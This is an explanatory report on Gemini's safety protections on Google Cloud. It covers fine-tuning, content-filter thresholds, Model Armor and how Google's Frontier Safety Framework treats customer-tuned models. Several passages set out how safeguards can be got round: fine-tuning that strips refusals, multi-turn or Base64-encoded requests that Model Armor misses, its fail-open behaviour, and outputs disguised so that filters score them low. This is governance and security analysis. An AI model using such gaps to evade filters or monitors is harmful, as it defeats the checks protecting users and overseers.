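# Fine-tuning and adjustable safety filters for Gemini on Google Cloud

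## Gemini on Google Cloud and the protections around it

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, which work with text, images, audio and video. Google Cloud, the company's business computing division, rents these models to other organisations through its Vertex AI platform. Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. They can also choose how strictly some filters block the model's answers, or leave those filters off, and they can pay to reserve capacity for their own traffic. Google has also published commitments to protect the same models against severe misuse. Customers can adjust some of the protections through settings on a web page, but they cannot change others.

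Most people who have used Gemini have used it in the consumer app, where Google builds the whole product and users simply chat. The app had reached 1 billion users by late October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Google Cloud's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $30.71 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier, though this covers the whole cloud business, not only Gemini. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that traffic through Google's API had grown 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. An API lets one program call another, and a token is a chunk of text about four characters long.

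Google Cloud's *Migrate from Google AI Studio to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* compares two ways for developers to use Gemini in their own software, the Gemini Developer API and Vertex AI. The Developer API requires only a Google account and a key. Everyone pays the same price on standard terms, and on the free tier Google may use prompts and responses to improve its products. Vertex AI requires a Google Cloud account with billing and a terms agreement. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, keep data in a chosen region and get round-the-clock support. Google promises never to use their prompts or responses to improve its products, and it makes the same promise to paying users of the Developer API. Google sends regulated customers, such as those under the US health privacy law HIPAA, to Vertex AI because the Developer API has no compliance certifications. Only Vertex AI offers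 full support for tuning and access to dedicated capacity.

Many of the customers are well-known companies. Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, quote Comcast, which rebuilt its Xfinity support assistant with the platform's tools, and Color Health, whose assistant checks whether people are eligible for breast cancer screening and connects them to clinicians. They also mention PayPal and L'Oréal. The person using one of these assistants is a customer of Comcast or Color Health and may not know that Google is involved. The business holds the account, writes the instructions and chooses the settings.

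Gerstenhaber and Bachman's post also announced that Google had folded Vertex AI into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026. The two executives described the new platform as "the evolution of Vertex AI", with added tools for building and governing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps). All Vertex AI services now come through it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list new names for dozens of products. Vertex AI Studio, for example, became Agent Studio, and Vertex AI Model Garden became Model Garden. The platform is easily confused with the Gemini Enterprise app, a workplace product through which companies deliver agents to their employees, and which is itself separate from the consumer app. Vertex AI is still the handier name for the platform, and it survives in Google's own tools, where the command that connects one of the optional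 safety services identifies the platform as VERTEX_AI.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's commitments on severe misuse are in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or the Framework for short. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, dates the first version to May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, to 17 April 2026. The Framework sets out how Google detects that a model has become able to contribute to severe harm, and what it does then. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, Google has defined them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyber attacks, and for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Others concern models that speed up or automate AI research. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels,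 which are lower and mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. Google uses two kinds of mitigation against these risks. Security mitigations keep unauthorised people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Deployment mitigations counter misuse of a model in service, and may include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws. Google says that releasing the weights, or modifying them without authorisation, may let someone remove the safeguards trained into a model. Fine-tuning is a modification that Google authorises and sells, so the Framework's rules for later versions of a model matter here. Those rules depend on whether the model's abilities have materially grown.

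### The path of a request

Suppose a bank runs a support assistant on Gemini, and an account holder types a question into it. The bank's software puts the question in a request, along with the bank's standing instructions for the model and any filter settings the bank has chosen, and sends the request to Vertex AI under the bank's credentials.

Google checks the prompt with a non-configurable filter, which customers cannot switch off, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags prohibited content. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, this content is usually child sexual abuse material. Filters like this rely on classifiers, which are programs, often small trained models, that score how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category.

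A prompt that passes goes to the model. Google has trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. This safety training is part of the model's weights, so every customer gets it and none can turn it off. If the bank has fine-tuned Gemini, Vertex AI also loads an adapter, a small set of extra parameters learned from the bank's examples. The base weights don't change, but the answer now depends on both the weights and the adapter, so the fine-tuned model might answer some requests that the base model would have refused.

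The bank's instructions, which Google calls system instructions, act at the same point and can be far more specific than any filter. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025) gives the example of a company that tells the model to avoid nudity, defines nudity for its own cultural setting and lists the exceptions. But instructions work only if the model follows them. Ahmed and Iyer, both product managers at Google Cloud, concede that instructions are in theory more susceptible than filters to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Safety training has the same weakness. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* warns that motivated attackers may still get past the default protections, and it recommends using those defaults alone only for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", which is unlikely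 to describe a public chatbot.

Filters also check the text Gemini produces. Google's non-configurable filters check for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and a citation filter can stop a response that appears to recite existing material. One page of Google's documentation counts the citation filter among the non-configurable filters, while another lists it separately. Configurable content filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The customer sets the threshold for each, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models they are off by default.

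When a filter blocks a response, it erases the text and, as Google Cloud notes, gives the model no feedback. The filters do not directly influence how the model behaves. A bank that switches off the dangerous-content filter therefore does not change Gemini's tendency to refuse, but it loses a check on whatever the model fails to refuse. If fine-tuning makes a model more compliant with harmful requests, a filter outside the model can still catch the result, as long as the filter is on.

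As a last protection, Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over customers' use of its generative AI services to look for policy violations. If the classifiers flag suspicious activity, Google may log prompts, and authorised employees may examine them and ask the customer for an explanation. A customer who fails to fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, can lose access to the platform or to Google Cloud services. How much Google logs and whether a person may read it depend on the customer's contract and the model. Because this process includes investigation and correspondence, it is better suited to stopping a pattern of abuse than the first harmful answer.

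### Optional tools

Customers can add their own protections. The most elaborate one Google sells is Model Armor, which screens prompts before they reach Gemini and responses before they reach the customer's application. Screening prompts fills a gap, because the configurable content filters examine only responses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes filters for the same four categories of harm that the configurable content filters cover, along with detectors for jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious links and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in text that a model reads. Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material is always on.

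A customer can turn on Model Armor through floor settings, which apply a minimum policy to a whole project, or through a template, which applies a chosen policy to a single request. Either way, the service can just record violations or also block them. If a company uses Google's standard command to connect Vertex AI through floor settings, Model Armor starts in the recording mode. It then blocks no attacks until the company turns on blocking, and it keeps a log of them only if logging is on.

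Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how Model Armor interacts with Vertex AI's own filters. With floor settings, Model Armor and the content filters both run, and the stricter verdict applies. With a template, Vertex AI ignores its own safety filters, and a request that specifies both produces an error. Adding a lenient template may therefore reduce screening. If the customer has configured nothing, "only baseline model behaviors are active," though this presumably does not rule out the non-configurable filters, which Google describes elsewhere as outside the customer's control.

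Google Cloud lists several limitations of Model Armor. It checks each prompt and response separately, without the rest of the conversation, so an attacker who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns is more likely to succeed. It does not decode text disguised in Base64 or another encoding. Its built-in connection to Vertex AI does not screen PDFs and other uploaded files, so the customer must call Model Armor separately to screen them. It also fails open, meaning that Google Cloud lets a request continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. This is sensible for a company that cares most about keeping its assistant running, but it means that no customer should rely on Model Armor alone.

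Customers can also use two cheaper or more flexible tools alongside it. Sensitive Data Protection finds personal or confidential data and can mask it before it reaches the model or the user. It can also block words that the customer lists. The other technique, which Google Cloud calls "Gemini as a filter", uses a second, usually smaller Gemini model to check whether a prompt or response complies with a policy the customer has written. Google rates this approach as highly robust, with extremely rare misses, but says it adds cost and delay. According to its release notes, Google Cloud also introduced semantic governance policies for agents in preview in June 2026. These policies check an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and against business rules written in ordinary English.

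### Who controls each protection

| Protection | Where it acts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Inside the model's weights | Google |
| System instructions | In the request, read by the model | Customer |
| Non-configurable filters | Prompt and response | Google |
| Configurable content filters | Response | Both: Google builds them, the customer sets the threshold or leaves them off |
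| Model Armor | Prompt and response, outside the model | Both: Google runs it, the customer switches it on and sets the policy |
| Sensitive Data Protection | Prompt and response, outside the model | Both: Google runs it, the customer decides what to detect and mask |
| Gemini as a filter | A second model call, before or after the main one | Customer, using a Google model |
| Abuse monitoring | The account's traffic | Google, within the limits of the customer's contract |

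Only some of these protections clearly fit the Framework. Google lists safety training, monitoring and account moderation among its possible deployment mitigations. It does not list filters that customers can configure, although "monitoring" could well include classifiers that Google runs for its own purposes. Most of what the configurable filters catch, such as insults or sexual content, is far from the severe harms that the Framework addresses, though the dangerous-content category comes closest.

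A business that lowers its filters is using a control that Google built for customers. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it adds new parameters to a model whose refusals depend on the existing ones. Reserved capacity, which Google sells as Provisioned Throughput, also matters for safety because a customer can use it to run a tuned model with the filters off. Which protections still work when a customer does one or all of these things?

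## What the Framework says about models changed after release

Google published version 2.0 of the Framework on 4 February 2025 and version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Version 3.0 added the critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, as Flynn, King and Dragan explained in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Version 3.1 introduced the tracked capability levels, a glossary and a fuller description of how Google manages risk, including a test for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

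### From first release to later versions

Before Google first gives a new frontier model to anyone outside the company, it carries out a critical capability assessment, which measures how close the model is to each critical or tracked level. Much of the evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which are tests built around particular threats, such as a poorly funded group that wants help with a biological weapon. Google says it tries to give the model suitable software, computing power and "other augmentations" during these tests, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Google may release a model that reaches no level, because it considers such a model too weak to contribute much to serious harm.

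A model that reaches a misuse level needs protections first. Google decides how strongly to guard the weights against theft and assembles deployment mitigations aimed at the dangerous ability. Its listed examples include safety training, finding and fixing jailbreaks, and rewards for reporting flaws, but Google does not commit to using every item on the list. According to the glossary, monitoring can cover prompts, answers and the model's written reasoning.

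Google then does a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with those protections in place. It may consider how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, how widely Google will release it and what rival models already offer. For a model at a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk of severe harm has fallen to an acceptable level. Google releases the model only after an unnamed "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. After release, Google may revise the assessment or the protections in response to monitoring and incident reports, and any material change to a safety case goes back for review.

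Later versions of a model do not automatically go through all of this again. Google reassesses a version's capabilities if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes that this gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The glossary's example is a version that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not. To check, Google typically compares versions after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run on a large dataset. It looks at things like the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and it may run a shorter set of early warning evaluations.

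Both conditions depend on a gain in ability. If a new version were no more skilled than the old one but far more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent, Google's reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold, yet the conditions would not require a new capability assessment. That makes some sense, because the assessment measures what a model could do without safeguards, which would not have changed. The loss of protection belongs in the residual risk assessment. But the Framework says only that Google may update the conclusions of that assessment, and it has no test for when a later version requires an update.

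### Customers, filters and Google Cloud

Version 3.1 does not mention customers or filters. "Fine-tuning" appears only in the phrase "safety fine-tuning", which means Google's own training of a model to behave safely. Google Cloud appears only in the web address of a link about security infrastructure.

The definitions are nevertheless broad enough to include a customer's tuned model. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, as a tuned Gemini's do. An external deployment is a release to an entity outside Google. Version 3.1 also makes its commitments in the name of "Google", whereas earlier editions used "Google DeepMind". A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, noted this change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google would therefore find it hard to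 argue that the Framework binds only its AI laboratory and not its cloud business.

But the process seems to describe Google's own product development. Google assesses "various checkpoints" that it selects, and a customer's tuned model is not obviously one of them. Google also could not practically run full biological and cyber evaluations on every assistant that a bank or retailer tunes to match its tone. It could more easily assess the tuning service once for each base model, by tuning the model as an attacker might and testing the result. The phrase "other augmentations" could cover this, but Google does not commit to it.

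### "Unauthorized modification" and authorised tuning

Google guards model weights against "unauthorized modification" partly because someone could strip out a model's safeguards. For models at a critical misuse level, it recommends a standard called Security Level 2+. The added precautions against intruders and disloyal employees include background checks on staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, uses similar wording in requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes this provision under the heading of weight security.

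Fine-tuning could make Gemini lose safeguards that Google trained into it without anyone breaching Google's security. A customer who fine-tunes the model with Google's permission is neither an intruder nor a disloyal employee. It is also debatable whether fine-tuning modifies the weights at all, because the adapter leaves the base weights unchanged.

There is good reason to treat theft and fine-tuning differently. A thief who runs a stolen copy of Gemini on private hardware escapes every protection at once, whereas a tuned model stays with Google, which can still check prompts, watch for abuse and close the account. Google is concerned with safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model", and fine-tuning mainly threatens those trained in. How much this limits the risk depends on how well the other safeguards work. Google does not make this argument in the Framework.

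### Tuning that weakens refusals

A company could tune Gemini on thousands of conversations in which the assistant always complies. The tuned model could then answer some dangerous questions that Gemini would have refused, even though the tuning added no new knowledge.

The Framework does not require Google to reassess this model's capabilities, because the model has no new ones. If the base Gemini model had reached no capability level, Google would regard even a version that complied with every request as an acceptable risk. If it had reached one, its refusals were probably part of the evidence that persuaded Google to release it. Google's example of such evidence is the refusal rate and jailbreak robustness measured in tests "run on mitigated models". Those results are weak evidence about a tuned version that refuses less.

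The best argument that the Framework covers tuned models comes from the factors Google may weigh in a residual risk assessment. One is the chance that its mitigations will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and a customer whose tuning removes a model's refusals, deliberately or not, has done something very similar. Google also says the process should enable it to detect substantial changes that invalidate its risk assessment. But it says only that it "could" consider these factors, and it might have decided in advance that monitoring was enough to make tuned models acceptable. The most defensible reading is that Google should consider weakened refusals when it decides whether to offer tuning on a model that has reached a capability level, but need not examine each tuned model afterwards.

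### Tuning that adds a dangerous skill

Suppose a security firm uses reinforcement tuning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The firm rewards Gemini for finding and exploiting software flaws, and after many rounds the model is much better at it.

This case fits the reassessment test far better. The model has improved materially, and if that brings it to the critical level for cyber attacks, Google's grounds for accepting the base model no longer apply. If the tuned model counts as a later version, and giving the firm access counts as an external deployment, Google should carry out a new critical capability assessment before the firm can use it.

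Google could dispute both of those conditions by arguing that the firm produced the new version and that Google released nothing, although the firm can reach the model only through Google's service. Even if the test applies, words such as "meaningful", "material" and "we believe" leave the decision with Google. Google would also have to notice the gain, but the comparison it describes draws on general benchmarks. A model that has become excellent at exploiting one type of software flaw might score no better on those than before. The shorter early warning evaluations would be more likely to detect the change, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

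Google might instead answer that it had allowed for such gains from the start. If it fine-tuned the model during the first assessment, a customer's tuning might add little that Google had not already measured. A principle in the Framework supports this approach. Google writes that its evaluations have to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing abilities out of a model than Google puts into assessing it. Still, Google could hardly anticipate every skill that a customer with expert data and a good scoring program might train.

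### Switching the filters off

A customer who leaves the dangerous-content filter off does not change the model's weights or abilities. This creates no new version, so the reassessment test does not apply. Leaving the filter off matters only if Google counted it as a protection when it accepted the model's risks.

If Google's safety case relied on the configurable filters, letting customers turn them off would weaken it, and "deactivated" would describe the situation exactly. Google lists output monitoring as a mitigation, and a filter that checks the model's answers could be seen as a form of it. But the configurable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, so a competent assessment must have assumed that many customers would not use them. A customer who leaves them off is therefore doing something Google planned for. Outsiders could settle the question if they knew which protections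 Google had relied on, but Google does not commit in the Framework to publishing that.

The changes are more worrying in combination. If tuning has weakened a model's refusals and its dangerous-content filter is off, abuse monitoring may be the main protection left against outputs such as instructions for a weapon, since the non-configurable filters mainly cover other content. A residual risk assessment could cover this combination, but Google does not say that it must.

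### Small and private deployments

Google says that small-scale and private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones, and it can count this in a model's favour. According to a footnote, Google may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, even if the model has reached a capability level, provided the governance function accepts the remaining risk. The glossary defines low-risk external deployments as small, private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations. Taken literally, this definition could cover a tuned model that only one company's account can call.

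Google's example, though, is "a small number of trusted testers", and Google may have no reason to trust a paying customer. A model that only one company can access may also reach many people, since a large company's support assistant may answer questions from millions. The number of users matters a great deal for manipulation, where harm grows with the number of people a model persuades, but it is a poor guide to some other dangers. A single determined group could be enough for a biological attack, and a private model would suit such a group well. Google allows for these differences by writing "may" and by listing scope as one factor among several. However, it gives no figure for what counts as small and does not say whether it adds up the risk from many small deployments of the same base model.

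### How other developers treat fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to Google's Framework, lists "enabling finetuning" as an example of a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. Such a change can require a new assessment if it makes OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Because a report on safeguards can become outdated even when the model is no more capable, this wording could cover weakened refusals, which Google's reassessment test does not. However, it seems to apply to the launch of fine-tuning for a model, not to every version that customers then train.

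OpenAI narrows its commitment in a footnote. If a model is below its "High" danger threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was glad overall to see the document updated. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

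OpenAI has also written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. For any developer that sells fine-tuning, fine-tuning on a customer's data is an obvious condition to include.

Amazon, which also offers AI models through a cloud business, is more explicit about customers. Its framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists "fine-tuning safeguards" among its current measures and describes them as training that makes models resilient to malicious fine-tuning by customers. The chipmaker NVIDIA promises to restrict at-will fine-tuning of frontier models without safeguards in its customisation tool. Neither passage sets a standard for how well the protection must work, but both companies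 at least treat customer fine-tuning as a safety problem.

### Who decides

Much depends on judgment, but Google does not say who would decide whether the Framework applies to a customer's tuned model. In its governance section, a single short paragraph, Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation. OpenAI's document is more specific. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The advisory group also decides whether the document covers a model when that is unclear.

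The post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* made a similar criticism. It called on Google to explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also objected that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" without saying when, in what role or with what information, and that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lack of a clear difference could also affect a tuned model, because a model needs a safety case at a critical level but not at a tracked level. The post still described version 3.1 as an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and stronger security. It did not discuss fine-tuning.

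Responsibility for assessing Gemini's risks may also be moving within Google. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 90 specialists who do this work would leave Google DeepMind in September for Google's public policy and government relations division. The governance section of Google's Framework is general enough to be equally accurate before and after such a move.

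Google partly answers its critics in the Framework. It concedes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It argues that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. It promises to review the Framework at least once a year, including whether it has followed its own rules, and it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google seems to allow more outside scrutiny in practice than it commits to in writing. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety and security report on one of its models, has sections on independent external testing for all three misuse domains.

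The Framework never mentions customer tuning. Google can fairly argue that testing every tuned model would be disproportionate, but that is a weaker defence of the omission, because Google could commit to assessing the tuning service for its most capable models without examining what each customer does with it.

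## Content filters that customers can adjust

Google Cloud defines the four categories that its configurable content filters cover. Hate speech means negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes, such as race or religion. Harassment means threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another individual. Sexually explicit content covers references to sexual acts and other lewd material. Dangerous content is anything that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities". Each category has its own setting, so a business can loosen one filter without changing the others.

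Google's lists of categories vary slightly between guides. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, adds civic integrity, which covers content that might mislead voters and is available only for some models and regions. *Safety settings*, the guide for the Gemini Developer API, adds jailbreaks instead. Vertex AI also has a jailbreak classifier, which examines prompts at no extra cost and stays off until the customer sets a threshold.

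### Two scores for each category

The filters give every response two scores in each category, both between 0 and 1. The probability score is the likelihood that the response belongs to the category, and the severity score is how harmful it might be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. Friendly insults can have a high probability and a low severity, while a history lesson that mentions violence can have the reverse.

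Each score then becomes one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The customer's settings depend on these levels, but Google Cloud does not give the cutoffs between them, and its sample outputs are hard to reconcile. A harassment severity of 0.19 is negligible in one sample and 0.22 is medium in another, which leaves almost no room for "low", yet a hate speech severity of 0.28 is low. The samples may come from different versions of the filters. A customer who writes rules based on the raw numbers should test them on the exact model it uses.

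Google does not update the configurable filters for a model it has already released, though it may improve them for later models. This keeps the filters' behaviour stable for businesses that have tested it. But if attackers discover a type of harmful answer that a filter misses, customers may have to move to a newer model to get a better filter.

### Thresholds and methods

The strictest threshold, BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, allows only content scored negligible. BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE also allows content scored low, and BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH allows everything scored below high. BLOCK_NONE and OFF block nothing. HARM_BLOCK_THRESHOLD_UNSPECIFIED applies Google's default.

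Customers who use the API can also choose between two methods. PROBABILITY blocks a response if its probability score reaches the threshold, while SEVERITY blocks it if either the probability score or the severity score does. At the same threshold, SEVERITY blocks everything that PROBABILITY blocks and sometimes more. The web console and the Developer API use probability alone. The console labels its three active thresholds "Block most", "Block some" and "Block few".

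Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method the Vertex AI API uses by default. Google Cloud's filter guide lists SEVERITY, while Google's *SafetySetting* reference page, last updated in October 2025, lists the probability score. The reference page is probably out of date, since according to a June 2026 version of the filter guide, PROBABILITY was the default only for models older than Gemini 1.5. Customers can avoid relying on the default by specifying the method in each request.

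### A worked example

Google Cloud publishes sample output for a response that the dangerous-content filter blocked. The response scored 0.95 for probability, which is high, and 0.43 for severity, which is medium. For hate speech it scored 0.11 for probability, which is negligible, and 0.28 for severity, which is low. Its harassment and sexual content scores were all negligible. Applying Google's rules to these scores gives the following results:

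| Threshold | Dangerous-content filter | Hate speech filter |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Blocks under both methods | Blocks under SEVERITY, allows under PROBABILITY |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Blocks under both methods | Allows under both methods |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Blocks under both methods | Allows under both methods |
| BLOCK_NONE | Allows, and returns the scores | Allows, and returns the scores |
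| OFF | Allows, and returns no scores | Allows, and returns no scores |

Any one filter can block the whole response. The dangerous-content filter would block this one at any active threshold, because a high probability is sufficient under either method. The method matters only for hate speech at the strictest threshold. If a customer turned the dangerous-content filter off but kept the hate speech filter at BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE with the SEVERITY method, the hate speech filter would still block this response, even though its hate speech probability was only 0.11.

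The choice of method would matter more if the dangerous-content levels were reversed, with a medium probability and a high severity. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, the SEVERITY method would then block the response, while the PROBABILITY method would allow it. A company that worries most about rare but very harmful answers therefore has good reason to use SEVERITY, which requires the API rather than the console.

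Google Cloud's code samples show how much the results can vary. Each one prompts Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, with all four filters set to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE. The filter blocks the answers in the Python and Java samples, which have harassment probabilities of 0.72 and 0.46, both rated medium. The answer in the Go sample has a probability below 0.001 and passes. Gemini can word its answer differently each time, and the filter scores the wording, so the same request might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, all three answers would have passed.

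### OFF and BLOCK_NONE

The OFF and BLOCK_NONE settings both let every response through in a category, but Vertex AI returns scores along with the text only under BLOCK_NONE. The customer can use these scores to apply its own rules. A company might, for example, hold back any answer with a medium severity score until an employee has read it.

Google Cloud also describes BLOCK_NONE as a restricted setting that is not available to all users on generally available models, but mentions no such restriction on OFF. This seems backwards, since BLOCK_NONE blocks at least as much as OFF and gives the customer more information. The restriction may be left over from a time when the filters were on by default and removing them was a bigger step, but Google Cloud does not explain it.

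Elsewhere, Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to any developer who already has a moderation system, without mentioning a restriction. Google still listed BLOCK_NONE as a Developer API threshold in November 2025, but the October 2026 guide lists only OFF and the three active thresholds.

### How accurate the filters are

Google Cloud concedes that the filters "might occasionally block benign content or miss harmful content", but does not say how often. There also appear to be no published independent measurements of their error rates. The closest thing to a figure in Google Cloud's guide is the claim that BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH stops "most" of the content that the filter classifies as dangerous, which is odd because the console labels that threshold "Block few". The claim also does not cover dangerous content that the filter fails to recognise.

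The block in the stubbed-toe example is at least questionable, because Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, and the universe is not an individual. A customer who uses the strictest threshold will probably see more blocks like this.

Google Cloud advises customers to test different settings to find the right balance, but this is difficult. Customers can't check whether a block was justified, because the filter erases the text it blocks. BLOCK_NONE would solve this by returning both the text and the scores, but not every customer can use it. Missed harm is also hard to measure, because Gemini refuses many harmful requests, and in those cases the filters have nothing harmful to catch. A good test needs answers that are really harmful, which most businesses don't have and may not want to produce.

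*Day 11｜Gemini API Safety Settings 實測全解* (Fngi, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, sets out tests for companies to run before launch, such as checking whether a support assistant's harassment filter stops ordinary insults at the medium threshold. The post gives the expected results but leaves the actual ones for readers to fill in.

Google Cloud also calls the filters robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. This reasoning has some merit, because a prompt that tricks Gemini doesn't necessarily trick a classifier that checks the answer. But an attacker could ask Gemini to disguise a harmful answer, perhaps as a code or a story, and the filter might give it a low score. Without published tests, nobody outside Google can tell how often this would work.

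### Off by default

Google used to be more cautious about the filters. In July 2024, it told developers that they could adjust the filters in Google AI Studio, its web tool for trying out Gemini, but could not turn them off. In March 2025, Google's *Understand and use safety settings* still described a default that blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google Cloud now lists OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and all later models, so the filters are off unless a customer turns them on.

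The filters are almost certainly off by default for Gemini 4 too. Google gives Off as the Developer API's default for "Gemini 2.5 and later models", and Google Cloud's rule for Vertex AI is just as broad. The app developers' guide lists Gemini 4 Argon among the models whose filters customers can adjust, but does not give a default for it. The filters would be on by default only if Google had made an undocumented exception.

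Google's documentation is inconsistent about this default, though. The filter guide gives OFF as the default, but its instructions for REST, a common way of sending requests over the web, mark BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default. In November 2025, months after the change, Google was still telling Developer API users that it blocked content with medium or higher probability by default. These statements are probably left over from older text, but they could mislead a developer into thinking that a filter is running when it is not.

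### What stays on

Safety training, abuse monitoring and the non-configurable filters all stay in place when a customer switches the configurable filters off. Google gives financial account numbers and national ID numbers as examples of the sensitive personal data that the non-configurable filters block. When one of these filters stops an answer, Vertex AI returns a different reason code than it does for the configurable filters, so developers can tell that changing their settings won't help.

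Developers who choose the loosest settings must still comply with Google's Prohibited Use Policy. A customer who disables the filters may also lose Google's indemnity, its contractual promise to cover certain legal claims.

It is less clear how much the filters protect against harmful prompts when they are on, because Google's descriptions conflict. Google Cloud says the configurable filters work only on responses. In the app developers' guide, which covers both Vertex AI and the Developer API, Google says they also check prompts and can reject one before Gemini answers. A Vertex AI customer who needs to screen prompts would be safer using the jailbreak classifier or Model Armor than relying on the configurable filters.

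### "Dangerous content" and severe harm

The dangerous-content filter partly overlaps with the risks in the Framework. The app developers' guide defines dangerous content more fully than Google Cloud does and counts instructions for weapons as part of the category, so a recipe for a nerve agent should qualify. A request for help with a cyber attack could fall under "harmful acts". Neither definition mentions hacking or specifies chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

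But the filter scores text by how dangerous it looks, whereas the Framework is concerned with how much a model helps someone cause harm. Google sets the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, compared with having no generative AI, and whether this adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". Some of the most useful help might not look dangerous. The dangerous-content filter might give a low score to an answer about growing bacteria that reads like ordinary laboratory advice, or to code that attacks a hospital's network but looks much like code that tests it.

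A separate classifier for these risks that customers could not switch off would therefore be valuable. Google suggests that something like it exists. In the app developers' guide, it describes protections in every Gemini model against cyber attacks, dangerous weapons and the exploitation of children. These cover all prompts and responses, and developers cannot disable them. But they could be safety training, a classifier or both. The guide's list of individual non-configurable filters includes only those for prohibited content and sensitive personal data. Google Cloud's list for Vertex AI is similar, although it describes prohibited content as "usually" child sexual abuse material, so that filter could cover other material too.

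Google has published other evidence that it uses or develops such protections. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on inference-time safeguards, which act while a model is in use, and on how well misuse safeguards cover cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model launched with "guardrail-free" access for vetted security defenders, which implies that everyone else gets a model with cyber guardrails. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough. It studies how to detect such requests in prompts using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

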